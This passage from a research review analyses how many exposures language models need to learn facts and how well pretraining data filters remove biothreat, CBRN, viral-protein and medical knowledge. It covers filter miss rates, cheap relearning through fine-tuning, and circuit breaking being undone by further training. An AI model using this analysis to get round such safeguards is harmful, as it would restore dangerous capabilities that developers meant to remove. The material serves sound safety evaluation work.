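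The change is abrupt because every person in the dataset appears equally often, so all the facts become worth storing at about the same point. The researchers prove that an ideal learner stores none of the facts below one capacity and all of them above a slightly larger one, with a gap no bigger than the capacity the facts take up. When the training data contains only equally frequent facts, no other data competes with them for capacity, and the theory predicts that the amount learned rises in proportion to capacity, as Allen-Zhu and Li found.

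In natural text, facts differ in frequency and cross the threshold at different points. This could help explain why average results are smooth, as in Smith and colleagues' sigmoid function of model size and fact frequency. Gu and colleagues expect individual facts to still show jumps in mixed real data, but expect those jumps to be less visible.

The theory assumes that training finds the best possible use of the model's capacity, and that the facts share no information with the web text. The second assumption holds for facts about invented people but not for most scientific knowledge. If a detail also helps the model predict other text on chemistry or biology, each bit of capacity used to store it reduces loss by more than the detail's own frequency suggests. The model might then learn the detail at a frequency below the predicted threshold.

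### The threshold frequency and its power law

The same reasoning gives a formula for the threshold frequency, the share of the training data that a fact must occupy before a model of a given size learns it. Suppose a model has M bits of capacity and spends all of them on web text. Its loss on that text roughly follows a power law:

web loss = C + A / M^α,

where C is the loss that no amount of capacity can remove, and A and α come from fitting the curve to models of different sizes. One more bit of capacity lowers this loss by αA / M^(α+1). Since web text makes up 1 − r of the training data, the saving averaged over all the data is (1 − r) times that.

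A bit spent on a fact saves one bit of loss each time the fact comes up. If it comes up with frequency f, the average saving is f. Storing the fact is therefore worthwhile when

f > (1 − r) αA / M^(α+1).

When the biographies are a small part of the data, 1 − r is close to 1, and the threshold frequency is approximately αA / M^(α+1). Capacity is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the threshold is roughly inversely proportional to model size raised to the power α + 1. Because this exponent is greater than 1, a model with twice as many parameters can learn facts less than half as common.

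To test the prediction, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 invented people into 100 groups, some of which appeared much more often than others, and made the biographies 1% of the training data. For each model size, they went from the most common group to the rarest and found the first one on which accuracy fell below 80%. The threshold fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of 1.152. The loss on web text gave α = 0.283, so the predicted exponent was 1.283. The two exponents are fairly close, but for a model 100 times larger, the measured one lowers the threshold by a factor of about 200 and the predicted one by a factor of about 370.

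The jump in the 410-million-parameter model came between 75 and 100 exposures in 32 billion tokens, or at about 2.7 exposures per billion. A model with seven billion parameters is 17 times larger, and 17^1.152 is about 26, so its threshold would be about 26 times lower, or about 0.1 exposures per billion tokens. In a training run of 1.5 trillion tokens, the larger model would need to see a fact about 160 times, and the smaller model about 4,100 times.

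This is a rough extrapolation from one small model and one kind of fact, but we can compare it with the learnability threshold of Chang and colleagues. One exposure every 10 billion tokens is at least seven times as often as their seven-billion-parameter model would need to retain anything from one exposure to the next. The threshold in the example should require more frequent exposure because the model must answer correctly, whereas theirs requires only that some gain in log probability remains.

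Expressing the threshold as a share of tokens also assumes that batch size doesn't matter much. When Gu and colleagues varied it by a factor of four, the pattern stayed the same, with slightly higher accuracy for smaller batches. But when Chang and colleagues cut the batch size to a sixteenth, the model retained a fact over far fewer tokens. The results may differ because Chang and colleagues changed the batch size more, or because batch size affects forgetting after a few exposures more than it affects accuracy after hundreds.

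The test on real facts used PopQA, the question set on which the LMEnt models scored poorly. Because the researchers couldn't count exposures in the training data of released models, they used monthly views of the relevant Wikipedia pages as a proxy. They defined each model's threshold as the lowest popularity above which it answered at least 60% of the questions correctly. Within the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, this threshold generally decreased with model size along a straight line on logarithmic scales, but the slope differed between families.

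Page views only approximate exposures, so this result is better evidence for the direction of the relationship than for its exponent. The data are also widely scattered. The researchers fitted one line to 30 models and used it to estimate the unpublished size of GPT-4 at 514 billion parameters, with a 95% confidence interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

### Fewer facts, each seen more often

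If each fact needs a minimum frequency, a developer may be able to teach a model more facts by deleting some from the training data. Gu and colleagues tried this with the 410-million-parameter model. They kept the mixing ratio at 0.2 and trained on random subsets of the 1.28 million people, so each remaining person appeared more often. They seem to have calculated accuracy over all the original people, including those they removed. The last column of the table divides that accuracy by the share of people they kept.

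| People kept | Exposures per person | Accuracy over all 1.28 million | Accuracy on those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million | 50 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | 80 | 1.2% | about 2% |
| 720,000 | 89 | 39.8% | about 71% |
| 640,000 | 100 | 37.5% | about 75% |
| 320,000 | 200 | 23.5% | about 94% |

Removing 560,000 people from the training data raised the number of facts the model learned almost a hundredfold. Most of the increase came between 80 and 89 exposures. This agrees well with the earlier experiment, in which the number of facts learned by the same model jumped between 75 and 100 exposures at higher mixing ratios.

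Developers can also make facts appear more often in the training data by writing them more briefly. The researchers continued training a partly trained model, also with 410 million parameters, on a mixture that was 10% Wikipedia biographies. They added short entries containing only a name, date of birth and occupation, while keeping the biographies' total share of the mixture the same. When the short entries equaled 10% of the original biographies' tokens, each fact appeared roughly twice as often, and the model learned four times as many dates of birth. At 30%, each fact appeared roughly three times as often, and the model learned 20 times as many.

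In these experiments, the researchers repeated the remaining biographies to fill the same share of the data, whereas a filter normally leaves the documents it misses at about their old frequency. A developer who later repeats high-quality pages, as the Olmo 3 team did, could make some of the missed documents more frequent.

The results still suggest that a filter's average miss rate is a poor guide to what a model will learn. Suppose a subject has 1,000 facts, each with 500 exposures, and a model needs 100 exposures to learn a fact in the planned training run. A filter that misses 10% of every fact's documents leaves 50 exposures to each fact, so the model learns none of them. If the same 50,000 missed exposures are spread evenly over only 200 facts, each of those facts has 250 exposures and the model learns all 200. A filter that misses only 5% could therefore let the model learn more facts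 than the filter that misses 10% evenly, if its misses are concentrated on a few facts.

Short entries create a similar problem for miss rates measured in tokens. A table of quantities or a list of questions and answers uses few tokens per fact. A filter that removes long articles but misses these entries could have a low miss rate by tokens and still leave many exposures to particular facts. No experiment in the paper filtered out a subject, so both points are inferences from how the models learned biographies.

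### How common material overwrites rare material

The capacity theory describes the best possible result of training, but it doesn't explain how updating the weights one batch at a time would produce that result. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism based on interference, in which updates from common material overwrite what a model has learned from rare material.

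The first experiment used a toy model trained on 32 regression tasks, each of which required it to predict several quantities from an input. The model's width limits how many features it can represent. The mathematically best choice is to rank features by their importance to their task multiplied by how often the task appears, and keep the highest-ranked ones that fit. This is close to the knapsack rule for facts, and the trained models followed it. Narrow models kept features of common or simple tasks and did poorly on rare ones, even though they could learn each task by itself.

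While a model still makes errors on common tasks, those tasks produce large updates that can overwrite the features it has learned for a rare one. Once it has learned the common tasks well, their updates become small and leave the rare features in place. A wide model has enough capacity to reach that point, but a narrow one keeps learning a little about the rare task each time it appears and losing it before the next time.

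To test this, Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then put all the missed examples into a single batch, which kept the task's overall frequency the same. Narrow models learned some of the task from the batch but lost it during the following steps, while wide models kept enough to build on the next time the task appeared.

The researchers then trained OLMo models with four million to four billion parameters from scratch on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted examples of two artificial tasks into this text: comparing two tokens by their place in a hidden order, and modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The examples appeared at rates ranging from about a thousand per batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rare versions, and they could also solve examples they had not seen in training. Spacing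 mattered here too, as loss on the comparison task was higher when the researchers inserted 100 examples every 100 batches than when they inserted one in every batch.

The researchers also looked for interference in the weight updates. They worked out which change to certain first-layer weights would most improve the comparison task, then measured the cosine similarity between that change and the updates from ordinary text. A similarity of zero means the two directions are unrelated. The average was 0.00008, with little variation, for the model with one billion parameters. For the model with 20 million, it was 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.09, so ordinary text kept disturbing the weights the task used.

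These experiments tested tasks rather than facts. A model can learn modular addition from different examples of the same rule, but it can't work out a person's city of birth from other people's cities. Still, learning either a task or a fact depends on the model keeping part of what it learned until the next exposure. The evidence that larger models keep more is not entirely consistent. Chang and colleagues measured similar rates of forgetting in models with one and seven billion parameters. Interference may be severe in very small models and matter less at the sizes they tested.

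### More exposures in place of more parameters

If larger models need fewer exposures, extra exposures should help a small model catch up with a large one. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a direct comparison in *Octen-WebGR*. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models for web search, training them to answer a query with a two-token code for the page users wanted. The experiment used 32 million pages with two queries each, and each model had first learned the task on different pages.

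| Model | Exposures to each query | Correct page ranked first, trained queries | Correct page ranked first, new queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 2 | 20.5% | 17.9% |
| 0.6 billion parameters | 16 | 67.4% | 14.5% |
| 14 billion parameters | 2 | 64.3% | 22.1% |

A small model with 23 times fewer parameters than a large one matched it after eight times as many exposures, using about a quarter of the computation. But it did so only on queries in the training data. On new queries for the same pages, the small model got worse with repetition, and its final score was barely above the 13.7% it had scored before training on any of the pages.

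Showing a model varied queries helped it answer new ones. For pages with enough queries, Xu and colleagues compared showing two queries eight times each with showing 16 different queries once each. Accuracy on new queries was 18.6% with the repeated queries and 30.6% with the varied ones. O'Neill and colleagues similarly found that models applied invented facts more reliably after training on varied examples.

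The researchers also found that adding more pages didn't reduce what a model retained about each one, once they allowed for how much training followed the exposures. They conclude that too few exposures limited their models, rather than too little capacity. This is consistent with the capacity theory, because the models trained only on search data, with no web text competing for space. The smallest model stored at most 0.69 bits per parameter, well below the 2 bits that Allen-Zhu and Li measured.

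These results come from a search company's report on its own models and private click data, so other researchers can't repeat the training. The models also had to produce a code for a page, which is a much narrower task than stating a fact in words. The tradeoff of eight times the exposures for 23 times the parameters may not hold in pretraining.

### Whether models get better at memorizing with practice

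A larger model may also need fewer exposures because it develops better ways of storing new material during training. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), Nguyen, Norman and Reddy trained small transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits. Random bits have no grammar or meaning, so learning about language doesn't help a model predict them. Some sequences appeared far more often than others, and the researchers counted a sequence as memorized when the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly.

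The models memorized common sequences before rare ones, but the rare ones took fewer presentations. In 12-layer models, a sequence ten times rarer needed about a fifth as many presentations, up to a limit that depended on model size. Nguyen and colleagues call this meta-memorization, because memorizing some sequences makes it easier to memorize others.

When researchers replaced all the sequences with new ones part-way through training, accuracy fell to chance and then recovered much faster than it had risen at the start. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new sequences after a single exposure.

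The improvement seems to come largely from the attention layers, which learn to pass on information that identifies a sequence, whatever its content. The feed-forward layers store the sequences. When the researchers put the old feed-forward weights back into a model trained on new sequences, it regained some accuracy on the old ones. Zucchet and colleagues give a similar explanation for the plateau in their biography experiments, during which models learned how to look up facts about a person.

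Chang and colleagues, however, found that OLMo gained no more from an exposure after 1.5 trillion tokens than after 170 billion. One likely reason for the difference is that the toy transformers began with random weights, while OLMo had already trained on 170 billion tokens by the earlier checkpoint and may have developed most of its general ability to store facts by then. The limit that Nguyen and colleagues saw at each model size also suggests that the benefit of earlier training eventually stops growing.

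The evidence on later checkpoints is mixed. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which later checkpoints tended to memorize more text, while Kim and colleagues found that later checkpoints learned less from new passages. The toy experiment shows that practice can greatly reduce the number of presentations a transformer needs, but it doesn't show that a large language model keeps improving this way throughout pretraining.

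## Filters that remove whole documents

If a fact has to make up a certain share of the training data before a model learns it, a filter can work without catching every document that contains the fact. *Deep Ignorance* describes an attempt to filter out biothreat proxy knowledge. Researchers from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. In one test format, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Anthropic reported a much smaller effect from a different filter. Differences in what each filter could miss and what each test measured help reconcile the two results.

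### From the blocklist to the classifier

The models first trained on 500 billion tokens of English web pages. They then trained on another 50 billion tokens, half of them from web pages and the rest from academic text, encyclopedia articles and instructions with answers. Developers call this second stage annealing.

To build the blocklist, the researchers started with 24,453 scientific papers on the target subject, which the makers of the test had collected. They used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to extract technical terms from 15,231 of the papers and classify each term as relevant or not. They also dropped any term with less than 40% of its occurrences in papers on the target subject. The final list has 6,178 terms, including some as general as "bioinformatics".

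The blocklist flags any document with two or more of these terms (more than two, according to one passage in the paper), which leaves about 375 million web pages unflagged. The classifier, a small model called ModernBERT, checks only the flagged documents and can return harmless ones to the training data. It therefore can't lower the blocklist's miss rate, and it raises the rate whenever it wrongly clears a target document.

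Short or informal documents seem the most likely to get past the blocklist. The scientific papers in the annealing data average fewer than 400 tokens, so many are probably just abstracts. A text of that length could state a target fact and contain only one listed term.

The classifier reads a long document in pieces and removes it if any piece scores above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers chose this low cut-off because they preferred removing too much to missing target documents. It removed about 5% of the annealing documents, compared with 2% at a cut-off of 0.5.

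The strong filter uses only the blocklist and removes every document it flags, which is 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak filter does the same for pretraining but adds the classifier for annealing, where it removes 4.96% of the documents. The blocklist alone therefore filtered the first 500 billion tokens for both main filtered models. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered models repeated a little of their data, possibly including documents that the filter had missed.

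### What the filter missed

On a test set of papers and rewritten papers, the blocklist caught 98.02% of the target documents. Its precision was 58.28%, so roughly four in ten of the documents it flagged were harmless. When the researchers added web pages to the test set, the blocklist caught 98.21% of the target documents, and its precision fell to 44.02%.

These figures provide little evidence of how often the blocklist misses ordinary web pages. They imply that it missed about 194 of 9,782 target documents in the first test, and that adding 1,027 target web pages produced no further misses. The researchers took those pages from documents the blocklist had already flagged, so it could not have missed any of them. The test includes none of the web pages that the blocklist lets through, which matter most.

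The other test documents were also fairly easy to catch. They came from the same collection as the papers that supplied the blocklist terms. A language model had rewritten some of them as lectures, articles or exams, with instructions to keep all the technical terminology in the lectures and articles. Someone explaining the same facts on a web forum might use far fewer of the listed terms, so the miss rate on web text could be well above 2%.

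The researchers did not measure how well their filters worked on the actual training data, because labelling enough of it would have been very difficult. They read samples of the removed documents and found many false positives, including a news story about oil prices during the Covid-19 pandemic, but these samples can't show what the filters left in. They argue that the filters must have caught enough, since the models' test scores fell nearly to chance. This is reasonable, but it means the test scores are also the main evidence of how much the filters missed.

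By a rough estimate, the two-stage filter with a cut-off of 0.5 could have missed nearly 80,000 target documents. It removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, or about 3.9 million. The estimate assumes that all of these were target documents and that they were 98% of the total number of target documents. The researchers also trained a model with this looser filter. Comparing it with the other models could have shown whether additional misses matter, but they left it out of their table of filtering results.

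### Scores with and without filtering

The test of proxy knowledge, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions written by experts, with four options each. Many are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore gave three other language models the options without the questions and removed the 405 questions that all three got right, leaving 868 for a stricter multiple-choice test.

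For a second test, they kept 1,076 questions that make sense without a list of options, and scored each possible answer separately. Random guessing scores 25% in both formats. The last column of the table shows the average score on four tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | Stricter multiple choice | Answers scored separately | General ability |
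|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist (the strong filter) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier (the weak filter) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

Filtering hardly changed general ability. The model trained with the weak filter had a higher average score mostly because it scored seven points above the unfiltered model on one reading test, so the higher average is not good evidence that filtering improves a model.

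The four filters can't be ranked on these results, because with about 1,000 questions, chance alone can easily move a score by two or three points. The models trained on documents the classifier had cleared did about as well as the one trained on none of them, so any target documents the classifier wrongly let back in made no measurable difference.

Filtering removed nearly all of the unfiltered model's lead over chance when the software scored the answers separately, but the filtered models kept half or more of it in the stricter multiple-choice test. The researchers suspect that seeing the options together lets a model eliminate some of them without knowing the fact. In another experiment, they added to the training data biology papers that a language model had rewritten to include false information. This often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the models became more familiar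 with the vocabulary and therefore better at guessing.

The filtered models' lower scores don't seem to come from a lack of practice with multiple-choice questions, because extra training on such questions raised the filtered and unfiltered models' scores by about two points each. But the filtered models may have had some weak knowledge of the subject that appeared only when they could compare the options.

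### How much a near-chance score can reveal

A model that scores near 25% may still know some of the facts. If it knew the answers to 30 of the 1,076 questions and guessed the rest, it would score about 27% on average, which is hard to distinguish from guessing on every question. On the same assumption, the unfiltered model knew about 160 answers. The filters therefore removed most of what the model would have learned, but they could have left a few dozen facts.

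At this model size and amount of training, the target documents that the filters missed taught the model little of the tested material. This is evidence that a filter can miss some documents on a subject and still work. It doesn't show how many exposures a model needs to learn a fact, because nobody counted how many of the remaining documents stated a tested fact. Some facts may have appeared dozens of times and others not at all.

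The results are much weaker evidence about larger models. The researchers trained only until the unfiltered model reached 50% on the original WMDP-Bio questions, and its knowledge was modest even for its size. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is slightly larger and trained on far more data, scored 46.3% when the software scored each answer separately, ten points more than the unfiltered model. A larger model should also learn rarer facts. If the power law that Gu and colleagues measured on invented biographies applied here, a model with 70 billion parameters could learn facts about 14 times rarer than one with 6.9 billion could, and the documents the filter missed might be enough to teach it. The conference version of *Deep Ignorance*, published in 2026, leaves tests at other sizes to future work.

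The researchers think filtering suits precise scientific knowledge because such facts come from a small part of the training data. They contrast this with behaviour such as writing toxic text, which requires no particular fact. They tested another team's model, which was trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed, and found it only slightly harder to retrain into harmful behaviour than an unfiltered model.

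### Further training and information in the prompt

A model may fail a test while much of the knowledge remains stored in its weights, as in the experiments where forgotten facts kept most of their gain in log probability. Further training can help reveal such hidden knowledge, which should return quickly. Training the filtered models on unrelated Wikipedia text did not raise their scores on WMDP-Bio. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add to a finished model to disrupt how it processes a subject. So the filtered models probably lacked most of the tested knowledge.

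The researchers then trained the models on the removed subject, using the 24,453 papers twice, for a total of 305 million tokens over about 10,000 steps. They report that the filtered models resisted relearning for that long, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. This is still a small amount of training, with about 0.06% as many tokens as the original run. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, describe the same result as the amount of training needed to recover the lost performance, and estimate that one run costs about $50.

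This figure assumes that someone already has suitable data. Creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and the researchers expect data on real hazards to be harder to obtain. The slow relearning also suggests that one or two missed papers on a fact would usually teach a model of this size very little. The model trained on each paper twice, about 150 million tokens apart, and the papers included those that the test writers had used for their questions. Recovery was slow even though other papers probably repeated some of the same facts. The comparison with pretraining is loose, however, because this training changed the weights in smaller steps than most of pretraining did.

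Filtering does not prevent a model from using information in its prompt. The researchers wrote questions based on 1,000 paper abstracts. The filtered models answered poorly without the abstracts, but when the prompt included the relevant abstract, they did well, as the unfiltered model did. They lacked specific facts but could still interpret text on the subject. An AI system with a search tool could therefore find information that its developer had filtered out, though the researchers point out that a person could use the same tool directly. Circuit breaking made the filtered models worse at using the abstracts, but it stopped working after further training on the subject.

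A developer that controls access to its model could therefore train it without the sensitive information and supply that information from a database only to trusted users. But the same ability to understand the subject probably also helps the model learn from documents the filter missed.

### Anthropic's smaller reduction

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that Anthropic built to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier scored every document, without first using a blocklist to narrow the set. The researchers trained a medium-sized model from scratch on the filtered data and compared it with one trained on unfiltered data.

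Accuracy on multiple-choice questions from WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ± 0.4 points). Random guessing would score 25%, so the model's lead over chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is the 33% relative reduction the researchers report. They found no significant loss on their tests of harmless abilities, including chemistry, biology and code.

Much of the apparent gap between the one-third reduction and the near-chance scores in *Deep Ignorance* comes from how the two studies measured knowledge. The near-chance scores came from a different test format. On all 1,273 of the original WMDP-Bio questions, including the easily guessed ones, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* reduced accuracy from 52.8% to 39.9%, and the weak filter reduced it to 41.2%. The filters therefore cut the lead over chance by 46% and 42%. The two studies also used different models and may have used different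 WMDP questions.

Documents that the filter missed could account for part of what Anthropic's filtered model still knew. Chen and colleagues had no labelled pretraining documents, so they tested the classifier on answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to harmful and harmless questions. The classifier's F1 score was 0.94, which would mean a miss rate of 6% if precision and recall were equal. If a fact had 2,000 exposures in the original data, about 120 would remain after filtering at that rate.

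The miss rate on real documents could be much higher. A larger classifier scored 0.96 on the artificial documents, but when the researchers combined it with the smaller one to filter the training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than a model trained without filtering. They suggest that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones for the classifier scores to be reliable. They also checked some flagged documents by hand and found the kind of information they wanted to remove, but this shows only that false positives were rare in the sample.

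Anthropic's filter may also have removed too little, since the 33% figure comes from a cut-off that caused no significant loss on the harmless tests. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* removed more than 8% of all documents, many of them harmless. Chen and colleagues don't give the share Anthropic's filter removed, so we can't tell how much stricter the blocklist was.

Even a perfect filter might have left the score above chance. The filtered data still covered ordinary chemistry and biology, from which a model could work out some of the answers, and it could get others by guessing well. If a model with no relevant knowledge could score 28% this way, then the filter removed about half of the relevant knowledge instead of a third. The published results can't distinguish this explanation from the other two. Telling them apart would require a filter with nearly perfect labels, so that missed documents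 could explain very little of what the model still knew.

### Protein models with more reliable labels

Protein databases come close to providing such labels, because they record which organism each protein comes from. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens. One filter removed all 434,907 proteins that the database listed as viral, less than 1% of the data. A broader filter also removed about 1.9 million similar proteins from other organisms.

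The table shows how much each filter increased the models' loss on viral proteins they had not seen in training.

| Parameters | Increase after removing viral proteins | Additional increase after also removing similar proteins |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.0005 (not significant) |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.0007 (not significant) |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.012 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.036 |
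| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.086 |

Removing viral proteins from the training data made larger models fall further behind unfiltered models of the same size at predicting viral proteins. It changed the loss on non-viral proteins by at most 0.008 at any size. Larger filtered models still predicted viral proteins better than smaller filtered ones, but the unfiltered models improved faster with size. In another test, the models predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between these predictions and laboratory results rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. A developer who cares about what a model can do, rather than how far it falls behind an unfiltered one, can't assume that a filter becomes safer as models get larger.

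Since the first filter left very few viral proteins in the data, most of the filtered models' improvement probably came from the permitted proteins. The last column of the table supports this, because similar proteins from other organisms mattered more to the larger models. But this transfer was limited, because when the researchers removed only some families of viruses, a model with 650 million parameters got worse mainly on those families and changed little on the others. The model therefore seems to have relied mostly on data from each family itself.

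The effect also varied widely between virus families, which the averages don't show. Among families with at least 20 test proteins, retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the total increase in loss in the largest model, while filtering had little effect on several others. A test of a text filter could be misleading in the same way if most of the drop in performance came from a few well-documented topics.

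Facts in text may behave differently from proteins. Evolution preserves patterns across related proteins, so a model can learn something about one from another, but it can learn the date of an experiment only if that date appears somewhere in its training data. The researchers also trained only one model for each size and filter. They did not leave a controlled number of viral proteins in the data, so their results don't show how scale changes the effect of a filter's misses. A study of token filtering with deliberate labelling errors addresses that question more directly.

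The filters' effects were also cheap to reverse. Further training on the removed proteins restored average performance on both viral tests at every model size, using at most 0.4% as many tokens as the original training. For the largest model, this cost between $47 and $79. Larger models cost more to restore because they had more performance to recover, even though they learned faster at each step. These costs exclude finding and preparing the data, which is easy for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the removed data.

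## A token filter with deliberate labelling errors

Researchers can measure how much a filter's mistakes matter by adding mistakes on purpose and training new models on the filtered data. Rathi and Radford did this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using a filter that removes medical knowledge token by token. They found that small increases in the error rate weaken the filter most when it is already accurate.

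### Medicine as a stand-in

Rathi and Radford chose medicine because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Their definition of medicine covers symptoms, diagnoses, treatments, medical devices, human physiology and disease, but leaves out psychiatry, public health and pregnancy. They wanted the models to keep their knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine.

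The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and trained on FineWeb-Edu, the dataset of educational web pages used in several of the biography experiments. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is about 36 billion tokens for the largest. This ratio is a common choice for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computation.

To label single tokens, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable kind of text. They picked out 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if at least two of these were unusually active. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activity, so that it could cover all of "insert the catheter" instead of only the last word. Finally, they used the labels to train a classifier that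 needs much less compute. It reads the text on both sides of a token, since "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program.

### Tokens and documents

Medical text was widely scattered. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens, and 37% were more than one-tenth medical. The remaining 40% contained a little medical text, which a document filter must either leave in or remove along with everything around it. The researchers' document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering did for the same damage to medicine.

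GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, provided an early hint that a model can learn from many scattered fragments of text. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), GPT-2 had some ability to translate between French and English, although filtering had left only 10 megabytes of French in its training data. Rathi and Radford describe this French as short passages inside English documents, such as a quoted saying. But 10 megabytes is well over a million words, so the most common French words probably appeared thousands of times each. GPT-2's translation ability is therefore not evidence that a model can learn a fact from a handful of exposures.

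The researchers tried two kinds of token filtering. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a marker, so the model never sees it.

The choice between masking and removal affects how much a model can learn from a missed token. Suppose a filter should catch the whole sentence "Aspirin thins the blood" but misses the last word. With masking, the model reads the first three words and trains on predicting "blood", so it gets a full exposure to the fact from one missed token. With removal, it sees only markers before "blood" and learns almost nothing about aspirin. An isolated miss should therefore do less harm with removal, though the researchers didn't test this separately.

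### Measuring the compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford compared filters by how much training computation each one effectively wasted on the removed subject. They trained a model on filtered data with an amount of computation C and measured its loss on medical papers. They then used a curve fitted through the unfiltered models to find the smaller amount, C′, that would give the same loss. The compute slowdown is C/C′.

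At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal. Larger models also trained on proportionally more text, so computation grew roughly with the square of model size. With a slowdown of 30, the document-filtered model therefore predicted medical papers about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters.

By the same arithmetic, a 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters. The smallest model in the series had 61 million and used only about 890 times less computation than the largest. If that was the smallest unfiltered model, the researchers must have extended the curve beyond their data, and the figure of 7,000 is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

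The slowdown also makes differences in loss look very large, because loss falls slowly as computation increases. For example, if each doubling of computation reduced the loss by 3.4%, a slowdown of 30 would mean a loss about 19% higher, and a slowdown of 7,000 would mean a loss about 56% higher.

A model never trained to predict medical words may also have a high loss simply because it rarely predicts them, so the researchers tested the largest models with questions. All the filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions but were not noticeably worse on subjects further from medicine. The models also answered common health questions in their own words. Another language model judged the token-filtered models' answers correct 10 to 20 times less often than the unfiltered model's. Document filtering had a milder effect.

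One of these questions was how adults usually get botulism, and the unfiltered model correctly answered that they get it from contaminated food. The document-filtered model also mentioned food, but listed the wrong bacteria and toxins. The model trained with masking gave bullying and social media as the cause, and the one trained with removal described botulism as a condition in which a larger or more complex cell forms in the body. The document-filtered model seems to have learned that botulism is linked to food, but not what causes it. A single answer is weak evidence, but text that a document filter leaves in could easily have this effect.

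### Flipping labels at random

For the error experiment, Rathi and Radford took the labels from their best classifier and flipped each one with probability r, from medical to non-medical or the reverse. If the classifier's accuracy before the flips is a, the error rate afterwards is

error rate = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a).

A label is correct after the random flips if it was right and wasn't flipped, or if it was wrong and was flipped. The classifier's accuracy was 0.89, so its error rate without any flips was 11%. With a flip rate of 10%, 80.1% of the labels were right and stayed right (0.89 × 0.9), and another 1.1% were wrong and became right (0.11 × 0.1). The error rate was therefore 18.8%.

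The researchers trained a series of models, with up to 521 million parameters, at each error rate. The compute slowdown fell roughly as a power law, so each doubling of the error rate divided it by about the same factor. A flip rate of 14% is enough to double the error rate from 11% to 22%, but reaching 44% takes a flip rate of 42%. The first few flips therefore weaken the filter most, and further flips have little effect once it is already inaccurate.

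The largest model in this experiment trained on about 10 billion tokens. If one-tenth were medical, each percentage point of misses would leave about 10 million medical tokens in the data. If the miss rate equals the overall error rate, the filter would leave about 115 million medical tokens with unflipped labels and about 195 million with 10% of labels flipped. Even the most accurate filter in the test would therefore leave far more than a few hundred documents.

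The 11% may also overstate how often the classifier is wrong, because it counts disagreements with the sparse autoencoder's labels, which the researchers acknowledge contain errors. The experiment has no results below 11%, where the power law would predict the largest gains from better labels.

Most of the flipped labels would have been on harmless text, since there was much more of it. These flips probably didn't make the filter look less effective, because removing ordinary text doesn't teach a model medicine. The filter must have become less effective mainly because other flips put medical tokens back.

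### How real misses differ

Random flips spread the filter's misses evenly across a subject. If a medical fact appears in 1,000 places and the classifier would have caught them all, a 10% flip rate lets about 100 of them through, and the same proportion for every other fact. A real classifier's misses are more likely to cluster in particular wordings or topics.

Average loss could fail to show the effect of clustered misses. Evenly spread misses give the model a sample of the whole subject, which should lower its loss on medical papers efficiently. If the same number of tokens came from one narrow topic, average loss would improve less, but the model might learn facts on that topic thoroughly. A filter with clustered misses could therefore have a large compute slowdown and still let through enough exposures to particular facts for the model to learn them.

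The researchers also ran two experiments with less artificial errors. In the first, they set classifiers of different quality to flag exactly 20% of tokens each, and found that the more accurate ones generally made better filters. In the second, they trained strong classifiers on labels from a weaker one. The token classifiers became more accurate than the weaker one, but the document classifiers became less accurate. A token filter may therefore be able to correct some systematic mistakes in its training labels.

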